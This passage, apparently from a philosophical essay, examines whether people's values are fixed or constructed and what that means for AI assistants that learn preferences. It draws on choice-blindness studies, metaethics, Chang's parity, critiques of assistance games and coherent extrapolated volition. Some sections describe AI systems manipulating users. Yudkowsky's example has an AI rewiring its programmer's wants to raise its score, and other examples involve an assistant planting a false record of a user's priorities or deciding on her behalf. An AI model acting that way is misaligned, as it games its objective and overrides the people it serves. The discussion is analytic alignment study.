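Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The high anchor raised prices by 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71, while they put the original effect at about 0.94. They capped answers above 100 cents, as the original study had done. Without the cap, the two groups' average prices were almost identical. Nobody can recheck the original experiment, because its data are lost.

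In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their statistics blog, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied that the replication was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one. Nearly half of all prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall. Simonsohn also repeats the study of consumer products in class every year, and the post presents that year's results as a successful replication.

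Larger reviews support a middle position. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies and weaker for random anchors. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers more kinds of judgement, finds that the effect stays large after correction for publication bias, but also finds evidence that it is reduced or absent when the anchor is a random number. Random anchors provide the cleanest test because a price that someone has chosen may be evidence of what a product is worth, so a buyer can sensibly follow it. Anchoring is real, but the evidence that a meaningless number can set what people will pay is weaker than it looked in 2003.

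### Defending a choice one did not make

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 40 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces from pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap, or later said they had suspected something, in only a third of cases. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. This failure to notice is known as choice blindness.

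The participants then chose again from the same pairs. They picked the same face as before 93 per cent of the time if there had been no swap, but only 57 per cent of the time after a swap. The experimenters assigned the swaps at random, so the false belief about the first choice must have changed the second.

This is good evidence that people's preferences can follow from what they think they chose. But something limited this effect, because participants returned to their original face 44 per cent of the time even when they hadn't detected the swap. The effect may also fade. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also studied this with faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, and found a change of preference soon after the swap but none a week later.

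Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, moved from faces to something closer to values by asking 160 people in a park to rate moral statements. Some statements were about current issues, such as government surveillance of email. Others were general principles, such as that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. A slip of paper glued to the survey then came away, reversing the meaning of two statements, and the experimenter asked participants to explain their ratings. At least one reversal was accepted by 69 per cent of participants, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first said. Participants missed half of the reversed issues and slightly more than half of the reversed principles. They missed almost a third of reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating, and those who said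 they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

The experiment doesn't show that these people had no moral values. Someone who cares about both privacy and welfare can argue sincerely for either side, and she may miss the reversal because she has no firm view about which matters more. She may also have forgotten what she wrote and trusted the page. The experimenters explained the trick immediately afterwards, so they could not find out whether anyone's view had changed permanently.

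### Reversed opinions a week later

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 participants rate political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's ratings to the opposite side of the scale. The researchers waited a week before explaining this to them. Participants accepted 52 per cent of the altered ratings as their own. When they rated the same proposals again a few minutes later, 73 per cent of the ratings for these proposals were on the new side. After a week, 41 per cent still were, compared with 12 per cent for proposals whose ratings had not been altered. The immediate shift was larger among people who had also given reasons for the altered rating. A second experiment with 232 people reproduced these findings.

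The 41 per cent figure could mislead, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they had held less confidently. A fairer measure also includes the changes they corrected. On that measure, altering a rating moved the later one by about 13 points on a 100-point scale after a few minutes and by about 5 points after a week, so part of the effect lasted, but people mostly returned to their original opinions.

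Results also differ between countries. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a survey during a Swedish election campaign. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and the altered surveys influenced how they said they would vote. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no such change in voting intentions in Argentina. Their participants were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that some trace of the original opinion remained.

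### Practice and long-lasting values

The economist Charles Plott proposed that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. On this view, people's first answers in a laboratory reveal little about what they want, because they have not yet learned it. The slot-machine player in Chan and colleagues' model learns what she likes this way.

The nine students' revisions to their answers about bets fit Plott's hypothesis, but the noise experiments fit it less well. Ariely and colleagues also had 53 students bid against one another for the chance to be paid for hearing the noise, in groups whose members had all been given the same anchor. Over nine rounds, bids moved closer together within each group, but the high-anchor groups' bids did not approach those of the low-anchor groups. The high-anchor groups earned an average of 59 cents per sound, and the low-anchor groups 8 cents.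 If these results are sound, practice can make people's answers stable without leading them to a preference they had all along.

People look much steadier in evidence collected over decades. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by Sears and Funk that followed people for almost four decades and found that their party affiliation did not change and only a minority of their individual attitudes fluctuated. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that political opinions can be stable in everyday life and still be flexible when someone starts to argue about them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on wants, goals, identity and values, and describes values as relatively persistent. People in many cultures organise their values around the same few dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Priorities shift as people age, and societies' values change as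 new generations replace old ones, but these changes are much slower than those seen in the laboratory.

These long-term studies measure underlying values more directly than the experiments do, but only in broad terms. Ana may have cared about both achievement and her family for twenty years. Her assistant could predict with some confidence that she will still care about both next year, but that wouldn't help it know which should matter more in deciding about the post.

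### When an AI system is part of the process

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, then rewarding the model for producing the kind of answer they choose. Wu (2026) tested choice blindness in this task in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers. On four trials each, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They missed 91 per cent of the swaps. One participant had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

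The 91 per cent figure does not measure errors in ordinary training data, because nobody secretly swaps answers in ordinary training. The participants were also judging unfamiliar text in which they had no personal stake. The experiment is evidence about stated answers, and it mainly shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a settled preference. Wu also reversed 30 per cent of the labels in a training set. The model still learned most of what it should when the reversed labels were on the clearest comparisons, but almost nothing when they were on the closest ones. A model therefore seems to depend heavily on the cases where people's preferences are weakest, which are also the cases where the question is most likely to shape the answer.

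AI systems can also change what people say they think. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, which suggests that it changed their attitudes, at least briefly. Wu cites more recent work in which language models with additional training were substantially persuasive on political issues. But a change of opinion does not show that a preference was missing before. If the assistant tells Ana something true about the laboratory abroad, she might change her mind about the post while applying the same values as before.

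Kanwal and Tran make the stronger claim that AI systems help form people's values. One of their examples is a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube recommendations. Another is an experiment in which automated agents encouraged particular pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and overall cooperation rose. Neither example establishes that anyone's values changed, because the first is an illustration and the second measured behaviour. A direct test would compare regular users of an assistant with similar people who don't use one, over months or years, measuring how they weigh competing values as well as what they think about particular issues.

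The choice-blindness studies point to a less obvious kind of influence, which needs no persuasion. A personal assistant may keep a summary of its user's priorities and refer back to it. Suppose Ana's assistant has wrongly recorded that her career comes first, and asks her to explain why. If she behaves like the participants in Sweden, she may accept the summary, think of good reasons for it and come to agree with it. Her answers would then seem to confirm the record, even though it was wrong when the assistant made it.

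### Whether any value lay beneath

None of these experiments shows that people had no values underlying their answers. Unstable answers could come from a definite preference that people misjudged, or from several values whose relative weights were unsettled. They could also come from people who had nothing relevant in mind, but an experiment could hardly establish this, since the questions might always have missed a value that existed. Most of the results also count against this explanation, because participants liked money, disliked the noise and preferred better wine whatever the anchor.

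Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, the parameter θ might stay fixed if it stands for Ana's values, from which she builds her preference about the post. The assistant could then be uncertain about a real fact, what she cares about, even before she has a preference. But her values favour neither option without a weight between her work and her parents, and the experiments find that people's answers are least stable about weights, especially in close and unfamiliar decisions like hers. If no way of asking her would produce a consistent weight, whether she could still have one is a philosophical question.

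## Constructivist accounts, on which valuing helps make the value

Whether there is already a right weight for Ana to give her parents against her work, or none until she settles on one, depends on what makes anything valuable, and philosophers disagree about that. Four questions show how their accounts differ for a machine that is trying to serve her:

1. What settles how much home should count against the post?
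2. When does it become settled?
3. Can an outsider, such as Ana's assistant, be uncertain about it beforehand?
4. Can the outsider change it?

### Value facts that hold whatever anyone thinks

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) defines realism as the view that at least some evaluative facts hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have on reflection. Suppose one such fact is that caring for ageing parents matters more than professional success. Then it was a fact before Ana received the offer, and it would still be one if everybody denied it. Her assistant can be uncertain about this fact just as it can be uncertain about the distance to the Moon, and talking with her will not change the fact.

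Realists do allow people's attitudes some influence on evaluative truths. As Street points out, they accept that if Hitler had valued peace and human rights, he would not have been morally depraved. They can also accept that what is good for Ana depends partly on what she enjoys. An assistant that gave her a taste for mountain walks would make a post in the Alps better for her, without changing the fact that enjoyment counts in favour of a life.

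Realists have a harder problem with evidence. Natural selection favoured creatures that felt moved to help their kin, so Ana would probably feel drawn to her parents whether or not family matters independently of what anyone thinks. Street argues that realists have two bad options. They can say that evolution had no connection with the independent truths about value, but then most of our judgements about value are probably wrong. Or they can say that our ancestors survived because they could grasp those truths, but that is a scientific claim, and she thinks it is a poor one. Realists dispute both points. If she is right, though, an assistant that watches Ana learns about her attitudes and perhaps nothing about the facts it is uncertain about.

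Russell's proposal doesn't depend on realism, because what Ana prefers can be an ordinary psychological fact, one that depends entirely on her attitudes.

### What may already follow from Ana's commitments

Constructivists think facts about value depend on valuing or practical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) uses a contrast from Christine Korsgaard to distinguish this view from realism. Realists of the usual kind think a way of answering moral questions is correct if it tracks truths that exist independently of it, whereas constructivists think an answer is true because a correct way of reasoning leads to it. On the constructivist view, people can still be wrong about their reasons, since they may not have done the reasoning or may have done it badly.

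John Rawls brought the term "constructivism" into moral theory in 1980. He was concerned with citizens who hold different moral views, each claiming theirs is true, but who still need shared terms for living together. In his best-known procedure, people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or convictions, and the principles they would choose are the just ones. Specifying the conditions of choice fixes the result, even before anyone has worked it out. An outsider can be uncertain about the result, but can change it only by getting people to accept a different procedure. This helps Ana very little, because although she might use Rawls's principles to work out whether an employer may reject applicants who have elderly parents, she must still decide for herself what kind of life to lead.

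Korsgaard tries to derive more from the mere fact that a person reasons. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer partly by appeal to their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves. Ana might value herself as a daughter and as a chemist. These identities give her obligations only if she endorses them on reflection, and Korsgaard argues that Ana cannot coherently endorse them without valuing the capacity for reason in herself and in everyone else. A Mafioso's loyalties fail this test. If the argument works, Ana has been committed to some things for as long as she has been reasoning, such as not deceiving her parents about her plans, and the designers of her assistant are likewise committed to not manipulating her.

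The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standard objection, that something can be a condition of all value without being valuable itself. Even if Korsgaard can answer it, both of Ana's identities pass Korsgaard's test, which does not rank them. Ana's assistant could affect which identity she endorses more firmly, but it could not make deception acceptable.

Street thinks that reasoning as such commits people to much less. On her account, people's reasons depend on the values they happen to start with, so a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued other people's suffering would have reason to cause it. Many philosophers regard this implication as a decisive objection, but Street accepts it. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, explains that on Street's view a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands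 scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

That scrutiny takes account of facts she doesn't know. In one of Street's examples, someone judges that she must get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that flying is the only way. She still has a reason to fly, because it follows from what she already judges. Similarly, if Ana judges that she must be with her father during his medical treatment, and the clinic has just moved it to the month when the post begins, she has a reason to stay even before she hears the news. Her assistant could be uncertain about this reason, and could discover it before she does.

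Sometimes a person's judgements conflict. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street gives priority to the judgement Beth holds more deeply, where depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to everything else she values. Ana's priorities might be settled the same way. If most of what she cares about rests on being close to her family, home already matters more to her, even if she finds the decision hard. The assistant's credence of 0.75 would then be about a hidden value that already exists.

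*Applications in Metaethics* includes the objection that the priority of deeper judgements is a substantive assumption about what people ought to do, and does not follow from the idea of valuing. Street replies that this priority only reflects whose reasons are in question, because a person should in an important sense be identified with her deepest values. The objection matters in practice because a designer who programmed an assistant to follow Ana's deepest judgements would be taking a side on whether she should ever act against them.

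It is also unclear which standpoint Street means. Schwartz and Velasco argue that claims such as "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follow neither from Ann's own practical standpoint nor from that of an agent in general. If they are right, even a complete list of Ana's judgements would not give the assistant everything that is true about her reasons.

Rawls, Korsgaard and Street all allow that something can be settled before a person works it out, so a machine can be uncertain about it. Constructivism therefore does not imply that values are open. But of the three accounts, Street's gives the assistant the most influence. If the assistant changes Ana's deepest judgements, it changes what she has reason to do, and no independent fact could make that change a mistake.

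### When a person's standpoint runs out

Ana's judgements about her parents and her work may be equally deep. According to *constructivism about reasons part 3* (2010), a blog summary of Street's work, a person with conflicting judgements can look for an implicit view about the trade-off, go with the judgement that is more fundamental to her, or accept that the conflict is a real dilemma. Street is reluctant to accept many dilemmas because she suspects that most come from missing information. But she allows that resolving one may require a radical choice, made for no reason at all.

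Levy argues in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* that Street's treatment of conflict has an implausible result. Someone at a café might judge that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also the reverse. Street holds that directly conflicting judgements like these are not genuine judgements, so neither can give her a reason. It seems to follow that she has no reason to eat either dish, although she is hungry and both are good. Levy distinguishes this from mere indecision, which is Ana's situation, since she coherently judges that there is something to be said for going and something to be said for staying. Street can allow that Ana has both reasons, but if nothing in Ana's standpoint ranks them, she can only make a radical choice.

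Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that choosing can do more than this. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose that neither going nor staying seems better to Ana, and that another £500 a year would not change this. Then the two are not equally good, because if they were, the extra money would make going better. They are still comparable, because a bad enough post would clearly be worse than staying. Chang finds it hard to believe that improving that post in small steps could at some point make the comparison impossible.

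Ana might not know which option is better, and then £500 would make no difference to her either. Chang replies that the same pattern appears when people compare the taste of a coffee with that of a tea, where they are surely the authority. The choice-blindness experiments give some reason to doubt that authority. Other philosophers explain such cases by saying that "better" is vague. Parity is a serious possibility for Ana, but her assistant could not take it for granted.

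Chang thinks that if the options are on a par, Ana can commit herself to one of them and thereby give herself a new reason to choose it. She might commit herself to the laboratory's work on malaria, so that it counts for more in her life. Chang limits this power to cases where the reasons a person already has do not settle the matter, so Ana could not create a reason to take a terrible job by committing herself to it. Unlike a coin toss, a commitment continues to guide her, and it would still give her a reason to carry on in her second lonely winter abroad.

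An assistant can have a credence that Ana will commit to the post, but not an accurate credence that the post already matters more to her, because on Chang's view that is not yet true. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang argues that AI designers wrongly assume that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. She wants machines to recognise when options are on a par and leave the choice to a person. In the off-switch game, the machine defers because the person knows something it does not. For Chang, when options are on a par, the machine should defer even if it knows every existing relevant fact, because the person has yet to add one. This corresponds to the case in which Ana's answer made the move good or bad for her. Such cases are hard to recognise in practice, because someone facing options on a par may hesitate just as someone who lacks information would.

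### Growing into a value

Ana may want to care about something that she does not yet appreciate. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, calls this aspiration. Her book *Aspiration* (2018) gives the example of a student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. The student cannot fully say why the music is worth loving, because she is taking the class to learn that. Until then, she may also need motives she already has, such as wanting a good grade. Callard says that the student acts on a proleptic reason, which the student knows is an incomplete version of the reason she hopes to have later.

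In a conversation on Minds Almost Meeting, her podcast with the economist Robin Hanson, Callard restricts the term "aspiration" to substantial values that a person comes to hold for their own sake. Wanting to like golf because it would help with networking doesn't count. Aspiration must also be something the person does. Callard is a little sceptical that outside forces can simply give someone a new value, as some people think, and in any case she wouldn't call that aspiration.

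Perhaps Ana applied for the post partly because the laboratory is famous, and partly because she hopes to become someone who loves slow, careful research. So far she finds much of it dull. An assistant that learned from her behaviour might conclude that she wants prestige and suggest a better-known laboratory with easier work. It would be right about what motivates her now but miss what she is trying to become. A good supervisor, who has already learned to love the work, would see this. On Callard's account, then, an outsider can know more than Ana does about the value she is trying to acquire. Its worth need not depend on her will, whereas for Chang it partly does, but Ana still has to learn to appreciate it herself.

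In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people what something is like, which they could not have known otherwise, and that also change what they care about most. Her main real example is becoming a parent, and her imaginary one is becoming a vampire. Someone without children cannot work out how much she would value being a parent by imagining it, and by the time she enjoys or regrets the result, her priorities might have changed. Paul suggests that she can instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she will become.

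A year abroad would probably change Ana less than having a child, and she can ask people who have made similar moves. Critics of Paul make the same point about parenthood, since there is plenty of evidence about how parents feel. Paul doubts that a choice made simply by following such statistics would be fully the person's own. The assistant can still use them to form a reasonable credence about how Ana would feel after a year away. But if its advice affects whether she goes, it also affects which values she ends up with, so those values are open and not merely forthcoming.

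| Account | What settles the weight of home against the post | When | Can an outsider be uncertain beforehand? | Can an outsider change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts independent of anyone's attitudes | Before Ana considers it | Yes | Only by changing her circumstances or tastes |
| Rawls | Nothing; the procedure settles only shared principles | Principles: once the procedure is specified | About the principles, yes | Principles: only through a different procedure |
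| Korsgaard | Which identities she endorses, within limits that bind every reasoner | Limits: already; the rest: when she endorses it | Yes | Her endorsements, but not the limits |
| Street | What follows from her own judgements | When she holds those judgements | Yes | Yes, by changing the judgements |
| Chang | Her commitment, if the options are on a par | When she commits | Only about what she will do | Yes, by influencing her commitment |
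| Callard | A value that she learns to appreciate | Gradually, as she learns | Yes, and the outsider may understand it better | It can help or hinder her learning |
| Paul | The experience itself | While she lives through it | Yes, using other people's reports | Yes, by affecting which experiences she has |

### Predicting a decision and making it

If Ana's commitment would settle the matter, the assistant might try to save time by predicting it. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explains why a person's relation to her own mind is not only one of prediction. Asked whether she will take the post, Ana could look at the evidence about herself, as a friend would, and reply that she usually gives in to flattery. Or she could think about the laboratory and her parents and make up her mind. Moran thinks that someone who could answer only in the first way would be estranged from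 her own attitudes, even if her predictions were always right.

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) traces the distinction to Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire, and explains it by the different reasons that bear on predicting and deciding. A tennis player who predicts she will lose considers how good her opponent is, while a player who decides to lose considers what she would gain. Both expect to lose, but evidence that someone will lose, however strong, is not a decision to lose. In another example, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She may be certain they will succeed, but for her to walk intentionally, they must still get her to decide to walk, and she will decide for reasons such as the fresh air.

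Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent confident that Ana will commit to the post. Its prediction is right, but it accepts on her behalf before she has decided. If the two options were on a par, her commitment would have given her a further reason to go. Without it, she is abroad for reasons that never outweighed her reasons to stay. She may commit to her new life later, but that commitment will be her own, made after the assistant removed the alternative. The same prediction would justify looking for flats near the laboratory, because that leaves the decision with her.

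Hieronymi rejects the conclusion, drawn by some philosophers, that people must set aside predictions about themselves while they are deciding. A woman who has not decided whether to adopt a child may still be confident that she will, because a close friend she trusts has told her so. She does not yet see her reasons in the way her friend expects, but as she comes to, her confidence in her friend only grows. On this view, Ana's assistant could tell her its forecast without taking the decision away from her.

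Ana could still use the forecast as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen White. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, while he can gain from doing so. Similarly, if the assistant told Ana that people who move abroad gradually stop phoning their parents, she might decide that she may as well stop now, and so make the forecast true.

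Hieronymi also separates how certain an outcome is from whether it depends on a decision. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of developing a fatal illness, whatever she decides. Someone else may be certain that she will marry her partner, but the marriage is still up to her, because she is certain only of what she will decide. A machine's credence therefore doesn't show whether a value is open. The assistant could be 99 per cent sure which priorities Ana will form and still have no existing priorities to serve. It could also be quite unsure about a preference she has had for years.

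### The Specification Trap

Austin Spizzirri, a philosopher at Belmont University, argues that assistance games make machines uncertain about the wrong thing. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised since, criticises every method that represents human values as a formal object and has a machine optimise for it. The argument combines three problems. Facts about what people choose do not imply anything about what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. And AI systems change the world in ways that make older descriptions of our values unsuitable. For instance, an assistant built to ask for consent may become so close to its users that they consent to things they would otherwise refuse.

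Spizzirri grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other methods. But they can represent only uncertainty about which utility function a person has, not about whether she has one. If values have no common measure, the true utility function does not exist.

This is a good objection to the parameter θ in the original model, but a weaker one to uncertainty in general. Suppose Ana has several values but no complete ranking. The assistant can still be uncertain about what those values are, which comparisons they settle and what she will do about the rest. Benavoli and colleagues' version of the off-switch problem already allows for such a person. Spizzirri replies to such proposals that a machine must eventually act, and must then weight the values itself, break ties arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Asking every time would be impractical and would again treat the person's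 choice as evidence of what ought to happen.

The complaint about practicality is fair, since nobody wants to commit herself to one of two nearly identical train times. The complaint about evidence depends on whether Ana's answer is a commitment between options that are on a par. If it is, her choice helps determine what she ought to do, so the assistant isn't inferring what she ought to do from what she chose. The assistant still needs the premise that her commitments count, which data about her behaviour can't supply. But the gap between facts and values rules out only doing without such a premise, and designers can state this one openly and defend it.

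The current version of the paper also considers a constructivist reply, in which designers give the machine Korsgaard's way of reasoning instead of a list of values. Spizzirri answers that designers would still have to choose between rival constructivist procedures, which give very different results, and that they cannot tell from behaviour which is correct. The procedure might also give different results in a world that AI has changed.

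A machine could respond by spreading its credence over the rival accounts, with perhaps 0.6 on Street's and 0.4 on Korsgaard's. It would then be uncertain about the right question, but that might not make it any safer. If nothing Ana says or does can change those credences, they give the machine no reason to keep listening to her. By Russell's own reasoning, it may as well average over them. This does damage the proposal, though for a different reason from Spizzirri's. The machine's reason to defer would have to come from what the accounts leave to Ana, such as which values she holds or which option she commits to, because it can still learn these from her or wait for her to settle them.

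Spizzirri instead proposes "open specification", in which a machine's values and its concepts of value keep developing through its dealings with people. An earlier version of the paper dismissed continual updating as a way out. The current version calls it the right direction but says that present methods only replace one fixed target with another. Spizzirri argues that Russell's framework keeps human correction going but still optimises for a fixed model of human preferences. Spizzirri has not shown that an open system could be built or checked, and acknowledges that people might manipulate its development or that it might drift away from human values. The proposal also concerns how the machine's values form. Ana's could still form badly, since an assistant that kept revising its idea of a good life would still be talking to her every day while she worked out her own.

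## Whether ideal reflection already settles what people value

Ana has not decided how much weight to give her parents relative to her work, but there may already be a fact about what she would decide after idealised reflection, that is, with full information, time and clear thought. Similarly, the product of 48,611 and 7,093 is fixed even if nobody has ever calculated it, and someone who has not worked it out can sensibly be 90 per cent confident that it is above 300 million. Ana's assistant might be uncertain about her values in the same way, as it tries to predict what she would decide.

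This is the best reply for anyone who thinks a machine can be uncertain only if there is a fixed fact to be uncertain about. If it succeeds, Ana's priorities look open only because they are hidden from both her and the assistant, and talking to the assistant can bring her closer to a result that was already fixed.

### A better-informed adviser

People often want the wrong thing because they lack facts. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in a post on the forum LessWrong, give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. Perhaps, then, whatever she would want if she were fully informed is good for her. But someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, while her fully informed self would not want to because she would already know them. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would advise the actual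 person to want. The philosopher Connie Rosati named these accounts ideal-adviser theories.

Peter Railton proposed the best-known version in 1986. On his account, Ana's good is what she would want herself to want if she were "fully and vividly informed" about herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that this makes a person's good a matter of natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. A fully informed Ana would know how her father's health will develop and what a second winter abroad would be like. If she would want the actual Ana to stay, staying is good for Ana whatever Ana now thinks, and the assistant can be right or wrong about it.

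In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton says we cannot know in advance how determinate moral judgements will turn out to be, and he expects no single kind of life to suit everyone.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why an informed person's desires should have this authority. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery would do no harm. Enoch argues that improving Ana's judgement likewise makes sense only if there is something independent of that judgement for her to get right. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that information lets people respond to their options as they really are. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best would vary the order of the flavours and have her cleanse her palate between them, without assuming that any flavour was the correct one to prefer.

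In his reply, Sobel justifies giving Ana more facts and experience, but he does not say how she should weigh two lives once she knows exactly what each would be like.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to a superintelligent machine acting for all of humanity. The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The machine would model people's minds and use a procedure (a "dynamic") to work out what they would want after those changes.

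Yudkowsky describes three ways in which the result can be less than clear:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Ana would readily accept advice based on news about her father's treatment, but might find the priorities of a vastly more intelligent Ana incomprehensible.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Ana's volition would be muddled if she would regret going once she went and regret staying once she stayed.
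- **Spread** is unpredictability. She might have a 30 per cent chance of ending up one way and a 70 per cent chance of ending up the other.

CEV therefore does not assume that every question about what people value already has an answer. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not made, Yudkowsky wants the machine to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". An early system that found too much spread and muddle would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, has the machine act only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings.

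Yudkowsky uses "spread" both for a result that is definite but too hard to compute and for one that is truly random. An assistant that gave Ana a 70 per cent chance of putting home first might not know the single endpoint her reflection would reach, or it might have correctly predicted that her reflection could reach several. Leaving her options open is sensible in both cases, but more computing power would find the answer only in the first.

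### A question that does not change when people do

Even if ideal reflection has a definite result, a machine might change that result by changing the person. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, illustrates this with an AI whose principle is "Do what I want". The programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain, and the AI scores 20 for providing 20 units of it. If the AI instead makes the programmer strongly want Y, which might be iron atoms, and provides 30 units of that, it scores 60. Forbidding the AI to change the programmer would not solve the problem, because the AI could then never speak to the programmer.

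Yudkowsky compares two calculators that are each given 2 + 3. One works out the sum, and the other works out what it will itself display, so any answer it displays is correct. An AI that serves whatever people come to want is like the second calculator. Yudkowsky argues that human moral thought is like the first, because "right" refers to a fixed question, too long for anyone to write out, about things like protecting people from harm and having more fun. If a drug made everyone love iron atoms, producing them would not become right, because people would be using the word "right" for a different question.

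On this view, an assistant that flattered Ana into caring only about prestige would not change what she should do, in the sense in which she uses "should" today. The machine cannot change its target, even though Ana's desires are easy to change.

In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked where a person's fixed question comes from. Suppose Mary values only her own pleasure, but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Is her question about her own pleasure, or about everyone's? Yudkowsky replied that it includes both her present aim and her readiness to respond to arguments, so extrapolating it may well lead to everyone's pleasure. On this view, changes that come from a person's starting point in this way count as moral progress, whereas forcibly rewiring Mary's brain would harm her.

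This helps, but it means the fixed question includes instructions for its own revision. Yudkowsky conceded that hearing the same arguments in different orders might send people into "distinct attractors", and that choosing any one order would be open to moral challenge. The calculator comparison fails here because 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2, whereas the combined effect of two arguments may depend on their order.

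### Comparing lives that one person could not live

Rosati doubts that an ideal adviser could compare the different lives a person might lead. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article on this, contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Someone's tastes will be the same whether she eats liquorice or peach ice cream. But in choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness, she also chooses which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate each life fully, she would have to be the kind of person who lives it. An adviser who could be both kinds of person would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

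David Velleman raised a related difficulty in 1988. The same facts may move a person differently depending on how she pictures them. Ana could know everything about a year abroad and still respond differently to a diary of it than to a table of how she spent her evenings.

Sobel once suggested that an adviser could most plausibly gain the necessary experience by living each life in turn, with her memory of the others erased, and recovering all the memories at the end. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out Sobel's own objections to this. Remembering a quiet life after living a hundred others may be nothing like living it. The process might also drive her mad, or make ordinary life seem so poor by comparison that she judged the actual person better off dead.

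Rosati also argues that an adviser's wishes may not matter to the person she advises. Someone without empathy may not be moved by what an empathetic version of herself would want for her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Ana already wants to become more patient, the advice of a more patient Ana has some authority for her.

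Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information. An account based on everything Ana is capable of knowing might avoid these arguments, and seems closer to what an assistant could use. Ana could talk to people who have made similar moves and spend a month at the laboratory without turning into someone else. But the less an idealisation includes, the more its result may depend on which facts she hears, how vividly, and in what order.

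### Family first or work first

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how much weight Ana gives to family, with the rest going to her career. She starts at 0.5. Thinking about her parents moves the number towards 1, and thinking about the laboratory moves it towards 0. Whichever she considers first moves the number half of the way to 1 or 0. The other moves it only a fifth of the way, because she considers it in light of what she has already concluded.

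If she thinks about family first, she moves from 0.5 to 0.75 and then down to 0.60. If she thinks about work first, she moves from 0.5 to 0.25 and then up to 0.40. She considers the same facts in both cases and makes no logical mistake in either.

The earlier scores for the post and for staying illustrate the consequence. The table adds two options: a year split between the two places and a sales job in a nearby city.

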